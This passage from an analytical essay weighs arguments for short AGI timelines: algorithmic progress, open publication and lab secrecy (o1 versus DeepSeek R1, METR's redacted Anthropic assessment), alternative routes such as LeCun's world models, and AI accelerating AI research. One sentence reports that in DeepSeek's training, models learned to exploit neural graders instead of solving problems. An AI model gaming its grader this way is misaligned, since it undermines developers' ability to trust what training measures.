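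Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, came to a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Apart from the transformer, he thinks, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have made training perhaps ten times more efficient. He counts longer context windows, adjustments to particular hardware, better data and new kinds of training separately. As a check, he considers nanochat, a program that can, for $73, train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from tuning to the hardware. These are guesses, but they illustrate how much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from sources other than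 better learning algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues more generally for the importance of data, but from experience and without detailed evidence.

A 2013 review by Katja Grace (cited in Hernandez and Brown, 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*) found that improvements in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving tended to be incremental and to form a fairly smooth curve over the years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains why this might be normal. When many people work on a valuable goal, they split it into subproblems, and a leap in one of them adds little to overall progress. The paper makes an exception for a paradigm shift large enough to create a whole new set of subproblems.

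One large idea can produce a smooth curve, so the smooth curves are a weaker objection than they seem. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine that everyone switched to transformers in 2018 and nobody improved the algorithm afterwards. As training runs grew, the transformers' advantage over LSTMs would grow too, and a statistician comparing the two would report steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern transformers would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against inferring the future scale of algorithmic progress from the past.

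The measure also makes it unclear what "as large as the transformer" means. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold saving equals about four years of growth. If the missing idea were large only in this sense, scaling would make up for it within a few years, and AGI wouldn't need it. DPiepgrass must have meant that the idea would give models an ability that extra compute does not. Training on chains of thought may be an example. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite equates it to ten times the pretraining compute, much less than the transformer's saving. But a commenter on the earlier version of Byrnes's post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, points out that this training made possible advanced mathematics and tool use that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

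### Whether a small team could find it

The 2017 paper on the transformer supports DPiepgrass less than it seems to. Eight people wrote it, but they had Google's hardware, and they completed a longer search by building on attention, a method that other researchers had introduced about three years earlier for translation.

Such a team can recognise a great idea only if the benefit shows up in small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from transformers in training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, which one modern AI chip can do in seconds. A graduate student could have seen that transformers were better, though not that the advantage would grow into the hundreds at larger scale. The Chinchilla scaling recipe nearly agrees with the older one for small models and diverges from it only for large ones. Byrnes notes that finding the mistake in the older recipe required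 many very large training runs, so a small team without much hardware couldn't have found it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers who are short of compute would develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Small teams may therefore be better placed to find an idea that makes AGI possible with little compute than one that works only in a huge data centre.

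In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that LLMs will never reach AGI and that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence that such a core exists is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out nearly blank. The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and computers without any change to that design.

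Based on his views about what the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one consumer gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the compute used for the LLMs of 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that. He expects the new paradigm to arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but stresses that nobody knows.

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but he offers counterexamples such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. The example still supports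 his point that a problem can stay open for a long time even when many people work on it, but it also suggests that new tools can lead to a sudden solution.

The brain shows that some learning algorithm needs far less data than an LLM, but not that people will find that algorithm soon. Byrnes himself says that scientists have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to learn how the cortex computes, and that dozens of theories still contradict one another. The genome's compactness is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a short description can be extremely hard to find. His argument is therefore better evidence that a small group *could* make the discovery than that it will happen by any particular date.

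### From discovery to use

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product built on it. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would lead to a successful product much faster, because developers spent most of those years scaling up and the data centres now exist. If someone found the idea in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model with as much compute as it needed.

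This is partly right, but scaling wasn't the only cause of the delay. His own list includes training on human feedback as a separate landmark of 2022, and ChatGPT depended on it. Some of the five years therefore went into finding another idea, and a new paradigm may also need further ideas before it becomes useful.

Chain-of-thought training spread much faster. About a year and a half after o1-preview, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. But developers could apply the new training to transformers they already had, using the same chips and much of the same software. A different kind of network would not have that advantage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that new algorithms have to work well on existing hardware and fit into existing systems. It concludes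 that if AI needs a major conceptual breakthrough, overcoming its current limits "could take many years".

Byrnes estimates that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. He argues that LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the beginning. In his view, anything that blocked such a system from superintelligence would also have kept it from being useful, so most of the research needed for superintelligence would be done by the time people noticed the system.

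Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in a comment under the post. He expected an incomplete and inefficient version of the new method to come first. Companies would combine it with LLMs and run it on huge clusters, so that AI could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also denied that a simple core implies fast development. He wrote that one could explain the essentials of a modern LLM in about 30 pages, but that developing them took many years of research. He estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took the Go program AlphaZero 30 to 300 times as much compute.

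Greenblatt's account fits the history of LLMs better, and it doesn't necessarily mean a long wait for AGI. A crude first version that needs a thousand times the brain's compute would be too expensive for a small laboratory but affordable for a large company. The company's data centres could then make up for the inefficient algorithm, which is a version of Alexander's point.

The companies also have to want the idea. Alexander thinks they won't risk new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, and that if progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have. On this view, the missing idea might already exist in a paper that nobody has tested at scale, and when it was discovered would matter less than when LLMs stop improving.

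A delay between the breakthrough and AGI matters most to the shortest forecasts. Lindy's law, counted from the transformer, gives a 36% chance of the breakthrough within five years. If AGI then takes another two years to build, the chance of AGI within those five years falls to 25%. If it takes as long as ChatGPT took after the transformer, the chance is close to zero. Over 13 years, a two-year delay lowers the chance only from 59% to 55%.

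## Open publication and the spread of ideas

DPiepgrass's third reason for expecting AGI soon was that researchers share so much of their work publicly. The history of the transformer shows two ways this can speed up progress. Its inventors started from a partial solution, attention, which another group had published. Google then published the transformer design, and OpenAI scaled it up into the GPT models.

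Publication can also save researchers from repeating one another's failures. Suppose ten groups are looking for the missing idea among 100 candidates, only one of which works, and each test takes a group a month. If the groups share their results and never repeat a test, they find the idea after 5.5 months on average. If they keep their failures secret and each tests the candidates in its own random order, the average is about 9.6 months. In this example, sharing cuts the average search time by about 43%.

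Secrecy wastes far more time if the groups have similar hunches. If all ten test the candidates in the same order, they take 50.5 months on average, no better than one group working alone. Real researchers probably fall in between, since they have similar training and tend to find similar ideas promising. But they publish successes much more readily than failures, so open publication saves less of this time than it could.

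### Papers, code, weights and methods

AI developers can be open about some parts of their work and secretive about others. A paper may explain a result fully, or report only how well a model performs. Published code lets other people run a program or repeat part of an experiment. A model's weights, which are its trained parameters, let anyone with suitable hardware run the model and train it further. But the weights don't reveal the training method, which includes the data, the rewards and the order of the steps.

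DPiepgrass's argument depends mostly on the publication of methods, because other researchers need to know how a discovery works before they can improve it. Published weights also help, because a small group that could never afford to train a strong model can download one and experiment on it.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, but it didn't publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, with its weights and a paper describing the method. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out, exactly the time between the two releases.

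The method turned out to be fairly simple. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and had it attempt each one 16 times. A program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer in the required format. Each attempt then received a score

*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation),

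where *r* is its own reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 attempts. Training made attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the reward for format, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one.

The researchers never showed this first model an example of good reasoning. Over about 5.3 million attempts, its accuracy on a competition for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read, so for R1 the researchers added examples written in a more natural style and further rounds of training.

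Most of the methods behind DeepSeek's reasoning model were public before o1 appeared. Researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better when they write out intermediate steps. The reinforcement learning algorithm was a simplified version of one that OpenAI had published in 2017. The simplified version, which DeepSeek's researchers had published earlier in 2024, doesn't need a second network to predict rewards. That network is usually about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek also didn't need an enormous amount of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the underlying text predictor took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixth as many as GPT-4.

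By releasing o1-preview, OpenAI also showed competitors that long reasoning could be trained, so they could commit people and hardware to it with much less risk. Its models' answers may have helped them too. Guo and colleagues report that some web pages in their training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say they did not include such text deliberately, but acknowledge that their model may have learned indirectly from those models.

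This case suggests that a method may stay secret for only a few months after a product built on it goes on sale. The 130 days don't include the time OpenAI had the method before the release, and DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea. The method was also unusually easy for others to work out, because it worked on a model of moderate size and the problems had answers a program could check. A method that helps only in the largest training runs would probably stay secret for longer.

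R1's weights and paper then gave everyone else a starting point. A later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes R1's training stage by stage, including a round on about 800,000 examples partly generated by the model itself. DeepSeek's paper also reported that the researchers avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning problems because, in large training runs, models learned to exploit such graders instead of solving the problems. Because DeepSeek published this, others didn't have to find it out for themselves.

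### What the leading laboratories publish now

The leading American companies have become more secretive about their methods. Epoch AI's database has a confident figure for the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, but only a speculative one for GPT-5 and none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kaplan's upper limit on training compute for most of the 2026 Claude models is a partial exception to this secrecy. The database does have estimates for leading Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

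AI companies have changed their policies on releasing model weights in both directions, but Meta, OpenAI and Google all keep the weights of their best models. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but a year later it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 but withheld those of GPT-5, which came out two days later and scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini.

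In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, and METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

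METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Under a similar arrangement, Anthropic published a redacted version of its August 2026 Risk Report and gave METR a private one, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's reason partly supports and partly undermines DPiepgrass's argument. The company evidently believes that published information still speeds up AI development, or it would have less need to redact it. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in secrecy, but it also knows what the redacted passages contain. But the redactions also show that some of the most useful information is no longer public. In 2024 DPiepgrass could reasonably say that researchers shared a great deal. By late 2026 that was still true of universities and many Chinese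 companies, but much less true of frontier laboratories.

### How far open models trail

If secrecy worked well, the leading laboratories would be pulling away from developers who release their weights. Epoch AI tests this by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the most recent date when no closed model was clearly better. Raschka instead looks for the first closed model that reached the same score on another index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of the lag in hacking skills from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists the result of a spatial reasoning test in which models interpret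 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

| Comparison | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, August 2026 (Semafor) | 4–7 months |
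| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |

The true lag is probably longer than the general indexes suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public tests. Leading laboratories also don't release some of their best models. Good scores don't guarantee practical value. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but they contrast R1 with 2026 models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of much of the coding work that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

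On Epoch AI's index, the lag has grown only slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a four-month lag is as large a gap in ability as an eight-month lag was at the old rate.

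These figures measure how long a lead in ability lasts, which may differ from how long a method stays secret, because a follower can match a score by discovering the same method, finding a different one or training on the leader's answers. The difference hardly matters for estimating how many groups could build AGI. If the lag stays under a year, several groups will probably have AGI soon after the first one does, provided they can afford the hardware and the first AGI doesn't greatly widen its developer's lead.

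### Who benefits from openness

The date of the first AGI depends on the leading laboratory, which can read everything its competitors publish while keeping its own work secret. Suppose its pace is proportional to the number of useful ideas it has, and half of them come from outside. If everyone else stopped publishing, it would slow by half, or by 10% if only a tenth of its ideas came from outside. By keeping its own ideas secret, it loses only the improvements others would have made to them.

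The leading laboratories' secrecy therefore mainly delays their followers. It has less effect on when the first AGI arrives, as long as universities and open-weight developers keep publishing. OpenAI and Anthropic could read DeepSeek's paper as easily as anyone. If an academic group finds the missing idea, it will probably publish, and a company with large data centres can then scale the idea up, as OpenAI did with the transformer. A leading laboratory that finds the idea itself can reach AGI first without publishing it.

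One objection to DPiepgrass is that the leading laboratory may no longer need outside ideas, because it has more compute for experiments than any university and its own AI systems do a growing share of its research. If so, open publication adds competitors without bringing the first AGI closer. Nobody outside the laboratories can measure how many of their ideas come from published work, partly because of the redactions. The two largest advances since 2017 both drew on published research, but large companies made them, so they don't show whether the leading laboratory still needs outside ideas.

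Secrecy also has an advantage for the search itself. In the example of the ten groups, a single company that employed all of them would find the idea in 5.5 months without publishing anything. Its staff could share failures they would never write up as papers, and a temporary monopoly on the result would help pay for more experiments. Open publication can narrow the search, because a striking result like R1 encourages everyone to work on the same method. Secrecy between companies still wastes effort, but less with a few large laboratories than with many small ones.

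### Too many papers

Openness helps only if researchers notice the important papers, and this has become harder. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 contains 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the expected surge in submissions to AI tools, which let people make progress on important problems without understanding them. It also reports that ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, has 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

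STOC's committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, each member has to read about 50. The conference now limits authors to five submissions each and requires them to explain the work in a video. ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one from people who have never published at a major AI conference. These limits protect reviewers' time, but the limit on newcomers could also shut out an unknown researcher with several good ideas.

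More papers may also mean more good ones, since AI has helped to solve real problems. But the number of expert readers hasn't doubled. If the missing idea is already in a paper that nobody has tested at scale, as Scott Alexander's argument allows, the extra papers make it easier to overlook. AI could help with the reading. STOC requires authors to post their papers publicly, which lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. But recognising a promising idea takes judgement, which METR and Epoch AI found to be models' weakest area.

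### Whether to post the idea at all

In an edit to the 2024 comment, DPiepgrass asked readers who thought the argument had merit whether to remove it, "lest changing minds in this regard is itself hazardous". If AGI needs a new way of learning and far less compute than people think, then persuading capable researchers of this might lead one of them to look for that way of learning. DPiepgrass also thought that AI safety researchers might invent AGI, because studying the safety of such systems would require working on them.

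DPiepgrass decided to leave the comment up for the time being, because showing the ideas to readers who cared about safety seemed better than letting them go on agreeing with a poorly framed picture of AI. The decision was probably right in this case. The comment didn't explain how to build a system with an explicit world model, and researchers already knew the general idea. o1-preview was so informative to OpenAI's competitors because it was a working demonstration, which the comment didn't provide.

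The worry is more serious for researchers who do have a working method. If they believe both that AGI is dangerous and that open research brings it closer, they have a reason not to publish it. But keeping the method secret prevents outside safety researchers from studying it, and R1 suggests that competitors may need only a few months to work it out.

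## Many possible routes to AGI

DPiepgrass's fourth reason for expecting AGI soon was that there should be many ways to build it. This argument is disjunctive, meaning that only one of them has to work. If language models stall, a different design may succeed, and if that fails too, researchers might copy the brain. The chance that at least one approach works is at least as high as the chance that the most promising one does, and it may be much higher.

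### What extra routes add

Suppose there are *n* routes, and the first has a chance *p*₁ of leading to AGI within ten years, the second a chance *p*₂, and so on. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to AGI, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%.

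If the five routes all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 10%, the same as for a single route. The truth is probably somewhere between full dependence and independence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared obstacle blocks every route, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, as in every row of the table below, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 34%.

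| Chance of a shared obstacle | Each route's chance without it | At least one of five succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% | 45% |
| 80% | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The argument therefore depends on how independent the routes are. More routes can't raise the total above the chance that no shared obstacle exists.

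Dependence between routes also affects what we should conclude from failures. If four independent routes fail, the fifth still has a 10% chance of success. In the example with a 50% chance of a shared obstacle, four failures raise the chance that the obstacle exists to 71%, and the fifth route's chance of success falls to about 6%.

It is also unclear how to count routes. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese transcript of a talk by LeCun with an introduction, divides work on world models into four approaches: generating video, representing three-dimensional geometry, simulating physics, and LeCun's own method. Counting these as four routes at 10% each, instead of one, would raise the total from 41% to 57% without any new information about AI.

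### The brain as proof of possibility

Philosophers made similar arguments before LLMs existed. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI will come unless something such as a disaster prevents it. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it too. Both arguments use the brain as proof that a physical system can have general intelligence.

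Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers several paths to intelligence far above the human level, including AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement and brain–computer interfaces. He argues that having many paths should make us more confident of getting there eventually, because progress can continue if one is blocked. He also points out a weakness in the argument from evolution. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, however rare that is, so our existence doesn't show the process was easy.

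Neither philosopher inferred an early date from the number of routes. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. DPiepgrass started from much the same premise but estimated 1 to 15 years, so the short estimate must depend on something else, such as the money and the number of people in the field.

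### The favourite and the alternatives

The leading laboratories are all pursuing one route, scaling up language models and training them further with reinforcement learning. They expect training on more kinds of tasks to supply the missing abilities. This route has produced nearly all the progress since 2024.

When one route is much more likely to succeed than the others, the others add little to the total probability of AGI. Suppose someone gives language models a 40% chance of reaching AGI within ten years, and each of four alternatives 3%. If the routes are independent, the total is 47%, only seven points more than for language models alone. But DPiepgrass thought that language models would stop at quasi-AGI without a breakthrough, and so couldn't count on that 40%. The four alternatives alone give 11%. The fourth reason therefore matters most to people who doubt LLMs, but it supports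 short timelines for them only if the alternatives are strong.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, to found AMI Labs. He considers LLMs useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company is building world models that learn from video and other sensor data, so that a system can predict the results of an action before taking it.

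Some developers train world models to predict every pixel of the next video frame. LeCun thinks this is a mistake. If a camera points at the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether somebody is about to walk in, and the current frame doesn't contain that information. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what is missing. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, explains the version for still images, which learns like this:

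1. The training program hides part of an image.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible part into a list of numbers, its representation.
3. A second encoder produces a representation of the hidden part.
4. A third network, the predictor, uses the visible part's representation to guess the hidden part's.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the gap between the guess and the actual representation, ‖guess − actual‖².

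Because the networks don't have to reproduce the pixels, the encoders can leave out details that nobody could predict. But the encoders could also reduce the gap to zero by giving every image the same representation, a useless result known as collapse. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. A newer way is to require the representations to spread out evenly in all directions.

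To control a robot, the model also takes a proposed action as input and predicts the representation of what will follow. It can then compare many actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

This approach is improving quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that a new JEPA raised the success rate over earlier JEPAs from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. When the new model learned by imitating demonstrations, it was only competitive with established methods.

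Leaving out detail isn't clearly the better choice. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned a detailed model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then improved by practising inside that model. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese digest of an English article, reports that Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. Its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, thinks the method needs only more data, computing power and refinement to solve the central problem of robotics.

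Others doubt that a world model of either kind would be enough for AGI. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum says people also reason about causes and other people's minds, and doubts that scaling up world models will reproduce this. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worries that "world model" is becoming a label for whatever current AI lacks. LeCun himself regards a world model as an essential part of an intelligent system, but not the whole of it.

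### Models that keep learning

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. He has described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and thinks the field is now returning to an age of research. He considers it a fundamental problem that models generalise far worse than people, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). He says SSI's research is about neglected aspects of how the human brain works, in a statement quoted in 卜's *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*.

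SSI has published no results. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Gilead, 2026) reports that the company has raised $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from the chip maker Nvidia, and has more than 50 employees. In July 2026 SSI announced that it would expand its compute tenfold within a year because its research had become "worth scaling", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia just invested in a company that sells nothing* (2026). Rumours in August suggested that SSI would soon release a model that updates its own parameters as it reads. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) noted that no model had appeared by 25 November. It estimated a 3% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 40% chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

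Nvidia saw some of SSI's unpublished research before investing, so the investment is evidence that the work is promising, but only weak evidence, because SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

Core Automation has said more about what it is looking for. Its founders are Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead the pretraining of Google's Gemini models. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that in 2024 Tworek thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece and that AGI might arrive in 2025. He now thinks the missing piece is learning after deployment. When a model fails at a customer's task, its developers collect the failures and retrain it, so most of the learning still happens in the laboratory.

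Tworek doesn't think a longer context can replace learning on the job. Developers can keep adjusting a model's parameters after deployment, but this takes a lot of data and can destroy older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Core Automation wants to build learning into the network's design so that the model can gain lasting skills from a few examples.

Anil also objects that a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, usually no more than about a hundred, before it has to produce the next word fragment. A model can get around this limit with a chain of thought, but only by writing out more text, which is slow and expensive. He and Tworek don't insist on abandoning the transformer. If they succeed by modifying it, their route will have been a variation on the main one.

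### Symbols, brains and emulations

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with rule-based symbol manipulation, an approach Marcus has long recommended. Google DeepMind has funded some of the best examples. In July 2024, its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, using neural networks to suggest steps and formal software to verify them. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard while reasoning in ordinary language. LLMs now often use proof checkers and other programs as tools, so this route has also partly merged with the main one.

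Brain-inspired research tries to find out how the brain learns from so little data and to write an algorithm that does the same. Byrnes expects AGI to come this way, but the commercial record is discouraging. Vicarious, founded in 2010 to develop AI based on the brain, raised about $250 million from investors including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. It had not come close to AGI when Google acquired it in 2022.

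Brain emulation would copy a particular brain instead of discovering the principles behind it. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, work out how each neuron and connection behaves, and run the result on a computer. Public agencies and charities pay for most of the brain mapping this requires. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how connections change with learning. In 2014 Bostrom judged that emulation could not succeed within about fifteen years because too much of the needed technology was missing. Emulation still adds very little to the chance of AGI by 2039.

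### Robots, cars and mathematics

LeCun's evidence against training on language alone comes mainly from the physical world. In September 2026 he told a conference of computer vision researchers that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher with almost no instruction, while no robot can. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, even though car makers have billions of hours of recordings. LeCun says the cars closest to driving themselves within limited areas depend on a lot of hand-built engineering, including explicit world models.

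LeCun also compares the amount of data in text with the amount a child receives through vision. The public text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second, and a child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, so the child also receives about 10¹⁴ bytes. (雷峰网 gives the waking time as 60,000 hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours.) He concludes that text contains too little information for human-level intelligence.

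The data comparison is the weaker argument. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive, while people write text to convey something, so the two can't be compared byte for byte. People born blind receive far less sensory data and still become fully intelligent. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the common complaint that LLMs need much more data than people do, since by LeCun's count a small child has received about as much as an LLM. Leading models now also learn from images, so an argument against text alone doesn't apply to them directly.

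The robots and cars are better evidence, but the limitation they show may not matter for AGI as defined here. Loading a dishwasher isn't cognitive work in the relevant sense, and a system could do a lawyer's or a mathematician's whole job without being able to load one. The limitation matters more if poor physical understanding also makes models worse at designing buildings or machines. The definition includes that work, and models have been weak at design.

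LeCun told the same audience that high scores in mathematics and programming don't change his conclusion. He is right that they don't weaken his evidence about robots, since they don't show that a model understands physical objects. But like Chollet, he also regards much of what AI does as accumulated knowledge and skill, not the ability to solve new problems. The recent proofs of old conjectures are evidence against that view, at least for problems that can be stated in symbols. They provide little evidence about how quickly a model could learn an unfamiliar physical task, and he considers speed of learning just as important.

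### From many routes to an early date

A route could lead to AGI but take decades. Brain emulation is the clearest example, but the same may be true of brain-inspired algorithms, which researchers have been looking for since long before 2024. Including such routes raises the estimated chance of AGI this century much more than the estimated chance of AGI by 2039.

Expert confidence isn't a reliable guide to which routes will reach AGI soon. Tworek worked at the centre of the most successful route and still expected AGI much too early. The founders of the alternative laboratories know their own methods well, but they also have to persuade investors.

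Groups pursuing the alternatives also have much less money. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026, the $1 billion that AMI raised would last about nine days, and SSI's $7 billion about nine weeks. This matters less if AGI needs a clever idea and little hardware, as DPiepgrass believed. Funding for alternatives could also grow quickly if, as Alexander expects, the large laboratories try them once scaling stalls. Until then, small groups have to do most of the early work.

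The routes are also linked through funding. LeCun has warned that there will be "a big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise prices or cut costs, according to TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026). Such a crash would make it harder for AMI and SSI to raise money too, even though their methods have little to do with the cause.

The routes may also share a technical obstacle. If AGI has to learn new jobs after training, an ability called continual learning, then world models and neurosymbolic systems need it as much as language models do. If continual learning proves very hard, most of the routes would fail together, and the lower rows of the table would apply. If somebody solves it, several routes could open at once, though language models would probably benefit first because companies already have the data centres and customers for them. If the routes do share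 this obstacle, the date of AGI depends much more on how many groups are working on continual learning than on how many different designs they are trying.

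## AI systems that speed up AI research

DPiepgrass's fifth reason for expecting AGI soon was that quasi-AGI, if it comes first, might help create real AGI. In 2024 this was mostly speculation. Since then METR has estimated how much AI speeds up research at a leading laboratory, so we can test this reason more directly than the other four. But the estimate measures how fast models improve at tasks that are easy to score, while the fifth reason also requires AI to help find an idea nobody has had yet.

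### How the loop works

To improve a model, researchers choose an idea, write the code for it, run an experiment and interpret the result. AI took over much of the coding first. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its shared codebase. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

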